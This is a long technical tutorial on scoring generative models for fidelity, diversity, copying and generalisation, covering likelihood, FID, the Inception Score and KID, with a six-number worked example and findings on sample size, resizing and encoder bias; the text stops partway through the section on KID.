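# How to score generative models for fidelity, diversity, copying and generalisation

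## What makes a generative model good besides how its samples look

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, called its training set, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The examples might be photographs of faces, shapes of bones, rows of a medical table or molecules. The training set is a sample from a distribution, the rule that fixes how probable every possible example is, including those nobody has collected. No one can write this rule down for photographs of faces. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes building a generative model as an attempt to estimate the unknown distribution from a finite sample of it.

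They also call the problem underspecified, because countless distributions are compatible with any one training set. One of them puts all its probability on the training examples. A model that learned this distribution would produce flawless photographs but never a new one. Comparing its output with the training set cannot reveal this problem, because the two match perfectly. Evaluators therefore use a held-out set of real examples from the same source that are not used in training.

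### The failures an evaluation should find

A model can go wrong in several ways, and one model can suffer from more than one of them.

- It produces unrealistic samples, such as a hand with seven fingers or a molecule that breaks the rules of chemistry.
- It drops modes. A mode is a region where real examples cluster, e.g. one breed in a collection of dog photographs. Mode dropping means that the model never produces that breed, or produces it far too rarely.
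- It reaches every breed but shows each in a single pose against a single background, so that variety within the mode is missing.
- It invents modes: many of its samples fall in a place where there is no real data, such as a cross between two breeds that nobody has ever photographed.
- It copies, returning training examples or near duplicates of them.

Mode dropping comes in degrees. In *Position*, which argues that all current scores of this kind are flawed, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) test for it in two ways. They start from data with ten modes and remove nine, either one after another or by thinning out all nine together. Partway through the thinning, a model still produces every mode, but in the wrong proportions.

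The phrase "mode collapse" is best avoided because people use it for different failures. Räisä and colleagues use it for a model that covers two real clusters with a single wide one. Bauer and Bindschaedler use it for a model that keeps producing the same few successful outputs. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, use it for the tendency of current text-to-image models to return nearly the same picture each time they are given the same prompt.

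### What looking at samples misses

Looking at the samples is the best test for the first failure on the list, because people are the authority on whether a photograph looks real. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed more than 1,000 paid participants single images, some real and some generated, and asked them to judge whether each was real or fake. The participants gave 207,000 answers about 41 models. The researchers deliberately limited the experiment to realism, and measured variety and copying by other means.

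Counting only how often a model's images fool people can hide a loss of diversity. Stein and colleagues tested DiT, a diffusion model (a model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step), with different strengths of guidance, a setting that pushes each sample towards the class the user asked for. With strong guidance DiT fooled people more often than with weak guidance, but its images within a class were plainly more alike. The same test also misses copying, because a copy of a real photograph looks real. Stein and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, reproduced some training images almost pixel for pixel.

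Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, found that people judged the diversity of images more accurately when told which attribute to compare. They showed annotators two sets of images side by side and asked which was more diverse. The researchers had composed the sets around ten pairs of an object and an attribute, so they knew the correct answers. With four images per set, annotators were right 30.0% of the time when the question named no attribute, which is about chance, and 82.5% of the time when it named one, such as the colour of the apples. With eight images per set, they were right only 53.3% of the time even with the attribute named, but 77.9% of the time if they first counted the distinct values in each set.

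The question itself partly explains that poor first result. The answer key counted only variation in the chosen attribute, so annotators who noticed other variation lost marks. The same ambiguity affects anyone who looks at a page of samples and calls it varied without saying which attribute varies.

Dropped modes are harder still to detect, because the evidence is missing from the samples. If a kind of image makes up 1% of the real data, a grid of 64 samples from a perfectly faithful model will contain no image of that kind with probability 0.99^64, or about 53%. Its absence from the grid is therefore little evidence that the model can't produce it. In *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) make the more general criticism that human inspection concentrates on individual samples and overlooks how well the model reflects the whole distribution.

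Evaluators who suspect copying often print each sample beside its nearest training image, but a model that stored slightly shifted training images would pass this check. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) demonstrated the problem in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. They cut a 28-by-28-pixel window out of every CIFAR-10 training image, then slid the window diagonally one pixel at a time and looked up the nearest neighbour of the result. In their examples, a barely visible shift of two pixels was enough to make the nearest neighbour a different image.

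### Likelihood and its limits

Likelihood is a classical measure that responds to several of these failures at once. It is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that a model assigns to held-out data, and in practice its logarithm is averaged over the held-out examples. A model that has dropped a mode assigns almost no probability to held-out examples from that mode, which the logarithm turns into a heavy penalty. A model that only stores its training set gets the worst possible score. Researchers often report the result in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits per pixel value that a compression scheme based on the model would need, so lower is better.

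The probability that a generative model assigns to a sample is often hard to obtain. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and it provides no formula for their probability. For models with hidden variables, finding the probability requires integrals that are usually too hard to compute, so evaluators use bounds instead. Companies keep the parameters and output probabilities of most commercial models private, as Manduchi and colleagues point out.

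An old workaround, the Parzen window estimate, places a small bell curve on every generated sample and treats the sum of the curves as the model's distribution. Theis and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Real training images, sampled from the true distribution, got an estimated log-likelihood of 243 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A crude model that picks at random from 10,000 cluster centres of the training images got 313, although its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity. Because the estimate ranked this model above the true distribution, using it to compare models is worse than having no measure.

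Even an exact likelihood can disagree with the quality of the samples. Theis and colleagues give an argument that takes one line. Let p be an excellent model and q a model that produces white noise, and build a mixture that uses p once in a hundred times and q otherwise. Nearly all its samples are noise. Yet for any image x,

log(0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)) ≥ log(0.01 p(x)) = log p(x) − log 100,

so the mixture loses at most log 100, about 4.61 nats per image, where rival models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands. Divided among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the loss comes to about 0.002 bits per dimension, too small to notice in most published comparisons. The argument works just as well if q is a lookup table of training images. The mixture then copies 99 times in a hundred, and its likelihood is still excellent.

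Trained models show the same disagreement as this contrived mixture. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, compared two diffusion models of CIFAR-10. They measured sample quality with FID, a widely used distance between generated and real images, where lower is better.

| Model | FID | Bits per dimension |
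| --- | --- | --- |
| EDM | 2.02 | 3.21 |
| VDM | 9.37 | 2.64 |
| EDM for the noisy steps, then VDM | 2.01 | 2.63 |

EDM has a much better FID than VDM, while VDM has a much better likelihood. The merged model in the last row matches the better of the two on each measure, so a single model can have both good likelihood and good sample quality. A proposed explanation is that likelihood depends heavily on fine pixel statistics, which VDM handles in the last, almost invisible denoising steps, while the look of an image depends on its overall structure.

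Likelihood also doesn't work as a score for single images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models give the highest likelihood. They found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, even though the models' training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling practically never returns such images. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, and images with less information had higher likelihood.

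For compression, likelihood remains the right measure, and Theis and colleagues conclude that the evaluation has to match the intended use. When the use is producing samples, the practical alternative is a score that needs only samples: a generated set, a reference set of real examples, and some way to measure the distance between two examples. (There are limits here too, since no procedure can estimate certain standard divergences between distributions from samples alone.)

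### Different names for the same questions

Several fields developed sample-based scores, each with its own words. The table sorts the words by the question behind them.

| Question | Term used below | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do individual generated samples resemble real data? | fidelity | specificity, precision, sample quality, realism |
| How much of the variety in the real data does the generated set reach? | coverage | generalisation distance, recall, often also "diversity" |
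| How varied are the generated samples among themselves? | diversity | uniqueness (absence of duplicates) |
| Does the model repeat its training examples? | copying | memorisation; the opposite is novelty or authenticity |

Scores in the same row of the table are used to answer the same question, but they are different quantities. For example, precision is a fraction of the generated samples, and higher is better, while specificity is an average distance, and lower is better. The term "diversity" needs the most care, because Stein and colleagues and Räisä and colleagues both use it for what the table calls coverage. Samples can be diverse without any coverage, as when a model generates many very different kinds of nonsense.

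Specificity comes from statistical shape modelling, where researchers build generative models of anatomy from sets of medical scans. *Evaluating Registration Without Ground Truth* (Twining, Petrović and colleagues, 2020) builds such models to judge how well an algorithm has aligned the scans. *Benchmarking off-the-shelf statistical shape modeling tools in clinical applications* (2020) defines specificity as the ability to generate only valid shapes, and measures it by the distance from each generated shape to the closest training shape. *A systematic comparison of generative models for medical images* applies the measure to images and warns that a model can score well by repeatedly generating one image that is close to a real one.

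In materials science, a larger value of the same distance counts as better. *Deep generative modeling for AI-guided inverse design of perovskite photovoltaic devices* reports the validity, uniqueness and novelty of generated solar-cell designs, and measures novelty by the distance to the nearest training design. As the researchers asked for more efficient cells, the average distance rose from 5.3 to 10.0, compared with a typical distance of 3.4 between neighbours in the training set. They interpreted this as exploration of new designs, but a shape modeller would interpret it as worsening specificity. The distance alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is right. Validity does not help either, because the method forces every design into the permitted ranges, which guarantees a validity of 100%.

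"Generalisation" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two established meanings. In shape modelling it is a distance, so lower is better. *On the Evaluation and Validation of Off-the-shelf Statistical Shape Modeling Tools* (2018) leaves one shape out of the training set, fits the model to the rest, and measures the error when the model reconstructs the missing shape. A version that needs only samples measures the distance from the missing shape to the nearest generated sample instead. In machine learning, generalisation is an ability, so higher is better. The review *Pioneering new paths* lists it beside sample quality and diversity as the model's capacity to go beyond its training data. *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, by Jiralerspong and colleagues, uses the related term "novelty" to mean only that samples differ from the training examples, which is also true of noise.

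From here on, generalisation means the ability to generate new samples from the distribution behind the training set. The generalisation distance is the average distance from each real example to its nearest generated sample. A model that returns its training set has the best possible generalisation distance to that set, but it does not generalise.

### The worked example

Six numbers are enough to illustrate most of these failures. The source in this example produces numbers between 0 and 8 half the time and between 30 and 38 the other half, spread evenly within each range. It has two modes with an empty gap between them. The distance between two examples is the difference between the two numbers.

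| Set | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Train | 0, 4, 8, 30, 34, 38 |
| Held-out | 1, 5, 6, 31, 35, 36 |
| Fresh | 2, 3, 7, 32, 33, 37 |
| Copier | 0, 4, 8, 30, 34, 38 |
| Half | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 |
| Off-target | −7.59, 19, 19, 19, 19, 45.59 |

Train and Held-out are real data, and the other four sets are the output of four models that learned from Train.

Fresh is what a good model produces. It puts three values in each range, and none of them occurs in Train or in Held-out.

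Copier returns Train and generates nothing new. Every value is realistic and both modes appear in the right proportion, so someone who saw only the samples would find nothing wrong.

Half has learned the lower range well, and its values there are plausible, varied and new. It produces no values in the upper range, so it is a clear example of mode dropping.

None of Off-target's values lies in either range. Four of them are the same number, in the middle of the gap, which creates a mode that the data doesn't have. The other two lie beyond the two ends of the data. The odd decimals were chosen to give Off-target the same average as Train and almost the same spread around it.

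## Setting up the comparison: reference data, sample size and features

In the worked example, subtracting one example from another gives the distance between them. For photographs, an evaluator first has to choose the real images to compare with, the number of samples, how to resize and save the images, and an encoder. The encoder is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, so that distances between images are meaningful. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

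Most of the evidence concerns FID, which encodes both sets of images with Inception-v3 and measures how much the two sets differ in the means and covariances of their features.

### Training data or held-out data

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes comparison with the training set as standard practice for FID. This is convenient because training sets are large and research groups can share one reference file. For example, *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) takes its real images from a batch that an earlier project published.

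This reference, however, rewards copying. In the worked example, Copier is at distance zero from Train, while Fresh and even Held-out, which is real data, score worse. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) removes this advantage by using held-out images as the reference instead. Copier then gets the score that Train would get, which is still excellent, so a comparison with held-out data alone won't reveal copying.

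Whichever reference they use, evaluators should also score a set of unused real examples as if a model had generated them. The result is the score that a perfect model could expect with the same sample size, preprocessing and encoder, and it is rarely zero. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) gives such values for real validation images: 1.68 with Inception-v3, 5.60 with CLIP and 14.19 with DINOv2, two encoders described below. A distance of 14 is therefore poor with Inception-v3 and as good as real photographs with DINOv2. (The paper uses these values to put six encoders on a common scale, in a score named FDr6.)

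If a model beats this control when the training set is the reference, its samples are closer to the training set than new real data are, and it may have copied training examples. The control is fair only if the unused examples come from the same source as the training set and there are as many of them as generated samples. *HistoFID* (2026), which evaluates generated microscope images of tissue, matches the sample sizes for this reason. If the held-out set is already the reference, the control needs a second held-out set.

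### How many samples to draw

FID computed from a finite sample is too high on average, and the error grows as the sample shrinks. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured this effect using two StyleGAN2 models, one trained on photographs of faces (FFHQ) and the other on photographs of cats.

| Real + generated images | FID, faces | FID, cats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
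| 50,000 + 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |

Each column uses the same model in every row. Repeating the evaluation does not reveal the problem, because the values for faces had a standard deviation of at most 0.06 over ten repeats.

The bias comes from sampling error. If the model is perfect, the true distance is zero, but two random samples never have exactly the same means and covariances. Because a distance can't be negative, every sampling error pushes the estimate up. Inception-v3 produces 2,048 features per image, so the estimate depends on about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, each with its own sampling error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for bell-shaped (Gaussian) features the bias can be as large as a constant multiple of d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of samples. Doubling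 the number of features can therefore require four times as many samples to keep the bias the same.

If the bias were the same for every model, using the same number of samples throughout would make comparisons fair. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it isn't. To a good approximation, the expected score from N generated images is

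FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N,

where FID_∞ is the value for an unlimited number of images and K depends on the generator. Suppose that model A has a true value of 5.0 and K = 50,000, while model B has a true value of 5.5 and K = 10,000. With 50,000 images each, A scores about 6.0 and B about 5.7, so the worse model wins. With 200,000 images each, A leads by 5.25 to 5.55.

Such reversals also happen with real models. Chong and Forsyth separately trained two GANs of identical design, and which one had the lower FID depended on the sample size N. Chen and colleagues cite a constructed case with 2,048 features in which FID consistently ranks two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

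Chong and Forsyth remedy this by extrapolating FID to an infinite sample. The evaluator generates 50,000 images, computes FID for 15 subsets of between 5,000 and 50,000 images, plots the results against 1/N, fits a straight line and reads off its value at 1/N = 0. They tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were accurate. A rough straight-line fit to the last two rows of the table above gives a FID of about 4.5 for the faces, compared with the 5.30 measured with 50,000 images.

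Straight-line extrapolation removes only the K/N term. The remaining terms shrink faster as N grows, but they matter when there are many features. Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. The ordinary estimate was 37.86. The straight-line extrapolation gave −9.13, which is impossible for a distance. A curve with one more term gave 6.92, and Relative Taylor Debiasing, a new method that estimates the correction terms directly, gave 4.90.

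They also tried their estimators on generators for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody knows the true distances for these generators, so accuracy here means closeness to estimates from 300,000 images. With Inception features, an improved version of the two-term curve was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight line was with 50,000.

Generating more images only takes computing time, but collecting more real data may be impossible. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID needed more than about 2,000 samples to clearly separate generated ImageNet images from real ones, while two other distances needed fewer. Many data sets are smaller than that. Räisä and colleagues want a score to stabilise by 1,000 real examples, and by their count only 55% of the data sets on OpenML, a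 public repository, have more than that. A Fréchet distance on 2,048 features is a poor choice for data sets with 1,000 examples or fewer.

### Resizing and saving images

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluators have to resize almost everything. Before shrinking an image, software must blur it, and the more the image shrinks, the more blur it needs. Otherwise fine detail such as hair turns into jagged false patterns, called aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the image library PIL adapted the blur correctly, but that two widely used versions of FID, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, did not.

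Shrinking one set of real face photographs once with PIL and once with the PyTorch code gave an FID of 4.36 between the two versions, when it should have been about zero. StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against the same photographs when PIL resized both sides. Changing the resizing software therefore raised the FID more than replacing the real photographs with generated ones.

When PIL resized the real images and the PyTorch code resized the generated ones, StyleGAN2's score rose to 7.45. This mismatch is easy to produce by accident, because groups often download precomputed features of the real images. Using the PyTorch code for both sets isn't a good solution. It lowered the score to 2.75, probably because aliasing destroys some of the detail that distinguishes them.

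File compression has similar effects. Parmar and colleagues saved real face images of 256 by 256 pixels as JPEG files at PIL's default quality, and the FID between these and the uncompressed originals was about 21, although people can hardly see a difference. They also trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches that the collection's makers had stored as JPEG files. Saving the generated churches as JPEG files too improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48. The model had not fully learned to imitate the traces of compression, so the file format supplied them. (Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, by contrast, changes FID by less than 0.01.)

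In some of Parmar and colleagues' tests, changing the resizing code changed which method, or which stage of training, had the lowest FID. They recommend storing images in the lossless PNG format and resizing them with an adaptive filter. Their clean-fid library standardises the evaluation steps.

Scores also depend on which copy of the encoder is used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got a FID of 5.30 for the StyleGAN2 faces with TensorFlow's Inception-v3 and 3.69 with PyTorch's, which has different weights. *StudioGAN* (2022) found that no single resizing method suits all encoders. It is therefore safer to recompute a competitor's FID from its samples than to copy it from a published table.

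### What the encoder responds to

Inception-v3 was trained to sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, which include several kinds of cat but no people or faces. Its features can omit anything that doesn't help with the sorting. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, which encourages features for the many things that people mention in captions. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images without labels or captions. Its training tasks were to produce consistent features for different crops of a picture and to fill in hidden patches. This training favours whatever stays recognisable from one crop to the next.

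Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of generated portraits with the most influence on FID were mostly outside the face, where Inception-v3 detected a "seat belt", a "bow tie" or a "mortarboard". They then checked whether such details could lower FID on their own. They generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2, weighted them to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 according to the weights. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, but the portraits looked no better, and the same distance computed with CLIP features fell by only 4.3%.

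It can also happen unintentionally. Projected FastGAN uses a network trained on ImageNet to evaluate its samples during training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that its faces were visibly more distorted than StyleGAN2's at similar FID, and its CLIP distance was also worse. A plausible explanation is that training with the ImageNet network led the generator to reproduce the details that Inception-v3 is sensitive to.

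In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan compared how six encoders respond to changes in faces. They made pairs of synthetic portraits that differed, as far as possible, in only one attribute, and they blurred single regions of real portraits. Inception-v3 was especially sensitive to hats and barely responded to blurred eyes. An encoder trained to classify race, age and gender was very sensitive to hair length. An encoder trained to recognise individuals responded much less to hair, but it did respond to blurred eyes, noses and mouths. CLIP responded to every change they tried. One encoder had been trained without labels on the same collection of faces used in the study, yet it still missed blurred eyes and mouths. Training on the right kind of image is therefore not enough if the training task doesn't depend on the important details.

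Many evaluators have moved to DINOv2, partly because Stein and colleagues found that its distances agree better with human judgement. In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2025) argue that DINOv2 also has a domain bias. They compared Projected FastGAN with DDGAN, which combines a GAN with a diffusion model, on three kinds of image. Their own score needs no trained network. It uses a fixed formula, the wavelet transform, to split each image into patterns of different sizes and directions. Lower scores are better in every column.

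| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Wavelet distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 685.9 | 1.388 |
| Faces | DDGAN | 7.64 | 199.8 | 0.408 |
| Satellite images | Projected FastGAN | 8.96 | 424.9 | 0.755 |
| Satellite images | DDGAN | 23.62 | 404.7 | 0.115 |
| Farm crops | Projected FastGAN | 4.68 | 171.6 | 1.442 |
| Farm crops | DDGAN | 26.23 | 232.9 | 1.357 |

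On the faces, where DDGAN's samples look clearly better, FID ranks the models in the wrong order and the DINOv2 distance ranks them correctly. On the crops, the DINOv2 distance gives the same order as FID. Veeramacheneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training data contained no agricultural images, but the data are not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

I would be a mistake to lean heavily on this one case.

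The two wavelet scores for the crops differ by only 6%, and the argument assumes that the wavelet order is the right one. Repeating Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection trick provides further evidence. It improved FID by about 50% and the DINOv2 distance by about 2%, but did not improve the wavelet distance. DINOv2 therefore seems to have some ImageNet bias, but much less than Inception-v3. The wavelet distance still treats its features as Gaussian, a weakness that *APEX* (2026) points out.

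An encoder's features are also a poor basis for scoring a generator that was built using that encoder. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trained generators to match the features of various encoders, then scored them with CLIP and DINOv2. The generator trained on Inception-like features did worse than its closest rivals on nearly every score, so its FID was a poor guide to its quality in other feature spaces. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* tests a new sampling method on SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features. On one set of prompts, the new method had the best DINOv2 distance, but two other methods beat it on a CLIP-based distance, which the paper regards as the more independent measure in this case.

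Reports should also name the exact version of the encoder. *GPIC* (2026) compared eight variants of DINOv2 and found that the distances changed with the variant, but the models' ranking stayed broadly similar (a concordance of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Data without a standard encoder

Some fields have their own encoders. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) lists I3D for video and ESM3 for protein structures. For tissue images, *HistoFID* uses several pathology encoders, including Phikon-v2, which was trained on 460 million image tiles.

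For tables, Räisä and colleagues compute features without a network. They rescale each numerical column so that the real data have mean zero and standard deviation one, and they replace each categorical column with one column of zeros and ones per category (one-hot encoding). Without the rescaling, switching a price column from euros to cents would make it count 100 times as much. Rescaling also makes numerical and categorical columns comparable, because two different categories are √2 apart, which is also the root-mean-square difference between two random real values in a rescaled column. The method has nothing to tune, but it treats "nurse" as no closer to "doctor" than to "pilot" and gives an irrelevant column as much weight as an important one.

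A network trained on the data can learn such relationships. When Veeramacheneni and colleagues recomputed FID for the faces with a network retrained on photographs of celebrities, the order reversed, with DDGAN scoring 3.15 and Projected FastGAN 5.60. But Räisä and colleagues warn that every decision about the network's design and training becomes a hidden setting of the score unless a whole field agrees on one network.

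Another option is a network with random weights. It isn't biased towards ImageNet classes, because it was never trained on them, but it also hasn't learned which differences matter to people.

### How varied the reference set is

Even with all these choices fixed, the same improvement in a model can lower FID on one reference set and raise it on another. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a network used in place of human ratings. Lee and Pak compared the output with six sets of real images, generating one image for each real one.

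As the images improved, FID fell on two face datasets, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but rose on ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO, which show varied subjects. The result on a sixth dataset, MJHQ-30K, was in between.

Lee and Pak described each collection by two numbers. Density is the average of −log d, where d is the distance from a real image to its 80th nearest neighbour in feature space, so tightly packed collections have higher density. Effective rank measures over how many directions the features spread:

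effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ,

where σᵢ, a singular value of the centred features, is the amount of spread along direction i. Features that spread equally along ten directions have an effective rank of 10, and if one direction dominates, the value is close to 1.

They then fitted a regression in which each collection has its own slope of FID against the number of steps. In separate models, density explained 70.7% of the variance between the slopes and effective rank explained 66.1%, so the two shares shouldn't be added together. With ImageReward in place of the number of steps, the shares were 54.8% and 53.0%. With DINOv2 features they rose to 82.7% and 83.7%, so the effect is not specific to Inception-v3.

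This is probably because FID mixes fidelity with coverage. It followed precision, a measure of fidelity, most closely on the faces, but recall, a measure of coverage, on ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO. If extra steps make the images better but less varied, and the reference set is varied, the lost variety can worsen FID more than the higher quality improves it.

Six collections are very few for percentages like these. The two face collections also differ from the other four on both numbers, so the result may be largely a contrast between faces and everything else. Density doesn't predict the trend well among the other four. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and ImageNet, yet its FID behaved more like the FID of the face collections. Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting density and effective rank alongside FID. Only reporting the two measures is practical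 for a model meant to draw anything, since a collection of faces can't test most of what it does.

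## Computing one overall distance between real and generated data

After choosing the reference set, sample size and encoder, the evaluator has two tables of features, one for real images and one for generated images. The scores below reduce these tables to a single number, although the oldest, the Inception Score, uses only the generated images.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute for human judges. It uses an Inception network as a classifier. For each generated image x, the network outputs p(y|x), its probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Averaging these probabilities over all generated images gives p(y), the overall mix of classes. The score is

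IS = exp( average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y)], which measures how far the class probabilities for one image, p(y|x), differ from the average over all images, p(y). The score is high when the network is confident about the class of each image and the images together cover many classes.

The usual procedure is to generate 50,000 images, split them into ten groups of 5,000, and report the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. Scores can range from 1 to 1,000. A model that generates ten classes equally often, each recognisable with certainty, scores 10, so the score is roughly an effective number of classes. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, objected that 5,000 images are too few to estimate p(y), the proportions of the 1,000 classes, and recommended computing it from all the images at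 once.

A more serious problem is that the formula contains no real data. The network learned from real photographs, but the score doesn't depend on which collection the generator was supposed to imitate. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) found that eight GANs trained on bedroom photographs scored between 2.40 and 3.46, while real bedroom photographs scored only 2.36. Barratt and Sharma altered the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 until it scored 900, although the images looked no more natural. Real CIFAR-10 photographs scored between 9.7 and 11.2, depending on the version of the network.

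In the worked example, suppose a classifier is certain that any number below 19 belongs to the lower range and any number above 19 to the upper range, and is undecided at exactly 19. Fresh and Copier then score 2, the maximum for two classes. Half scores 1, the minimum, and Off-target scores 1.26. These scores are reasonable, except for Copier's. But a model that produced only −1,000 and 1,000 would also score 2, as would one that produced only 4 and 34.

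### FID and the Wasserstein distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring the real data into the comparison. They started from the fact that two distributions are identical if a sufficiently rich family of functions has the same averages under both. In practice they compared only the mean of each feature and the covariances between features:

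FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½ ).

Here m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the generated features, and m_w and C_w are those of the real features. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. It grows if, for example, a feature that responds to grass is stronger on average in the generated images than in the real ones.

The second term compares how the features vary. A covariance matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere, and the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal. If both sets vary along the same independent directions, the term is Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)², where sᵢ and tᵢ are the two sets' standard deviations along direction i. The term also reflects differences in correlation. If grass and sky usually occur together in the real images but separately in the generated ones, the term is positive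 even if each feature has the right variance.

The formula comes from the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest possible average of the squared distances moved. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces this idea to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, after whom the Fréchet distance is named. The formula gives the exact squared distance between two Gaussian distributions, and a lower bound for other distributions with the same means and covariances. Inception features are not Gaussian. As Bińkowski and colleagues point out, they are never negative, and about 2% of them are exactly zero.

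The standard protocol has four steps:

1. Run all the training images through Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 outputs of its last pooling layer, just before the classification.
2. Compute m_w and C_w, and store them for later comparisons.
3. Generate 50,000 images, run them through the same network, and compute m and C.
4. Insert the four quantities into the formula.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) still describes essentially this protocol as standard. The formula works with any encoder, but the name FID implies that the encoder is Inception-v3. The small-sample bias described in the previous section affects every version.

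### The Fréchet distance by hand

The worked example has only one feature, the number itself, so the formula becomes

(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)².

The standard deviations are in population form, which means dividing by 6 rather than 5. Train has a mean of 19. Its squared deviations from the mean add up to 1,414, so its variance is 1,414 / 6 = 235.67 and its standard deviation is 15.35. Half has a mean of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 2.54. Its distance to Train is therefore

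(19 − 3.67)² + (15.35 − 2.54)² ≈ 235 + 164 = 399.

| Set | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to Train | Distance to Held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out | 19 | 15.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Fresh | 19 | 15.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Copier | 19 | 15.35 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Half | 3.67 | 2.54 | 399 | 394 |
| Off-target | 19 | 15.35 | 0 | 0.04 |

Half deserves its bad score because it never produces the upper range. Off-target doesn't deserve its perfect score against Train, which is better than the score of real held-out data, because none of its values could occur in the real data. Copier's score of 0 is correct as a comparison of two sets of numbers but wrong as a rating of a model that only copies. Fresh, the only good model of the four, comes third against Train.

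With Held-out as the reference, Fresh comes first, but Copier and Off-target are only 0.04 behind. The distance between the two sets of real data is also 0.04.

The Gaussian formula causes the mistake about Off-target. In one dimension, the true Wasserstein distance is easy to compute by sorting both sets, pairing their values in order, and averaging the squared differences. Against Train, this gives 2 for both Fresh and Held-out, 404 for Half and 134.5 for Off-target. Copier still gets 0, so a more exact distance does not help detect copying.

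### Comparing averages of similarities: KID and CMMD

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two distributions without fitting a Gaussian to either. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two examples are. Let x and x′ be independent generated examples, and y and y′ independent real ones. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same, because all three averages are then equal. It is positive if they differ in a way the kernel can detect, because examples are then, on balance, more similar to others from their own distribution than to those from the other.

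The kernel determines which differences between real and generated data MMD measures. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) describes a kernel as implicitly converting each example into a new, often much longer list of features, and MMD² as the squared distance between the average list for the real data and the average list for the generated data. With the simplest kernel, the product x·y, the list is unchanged, so MMD compares only the means of the original features.

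The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, is the MMD² that Bińkowski and colleagues proposed for Inception features. Its kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³,

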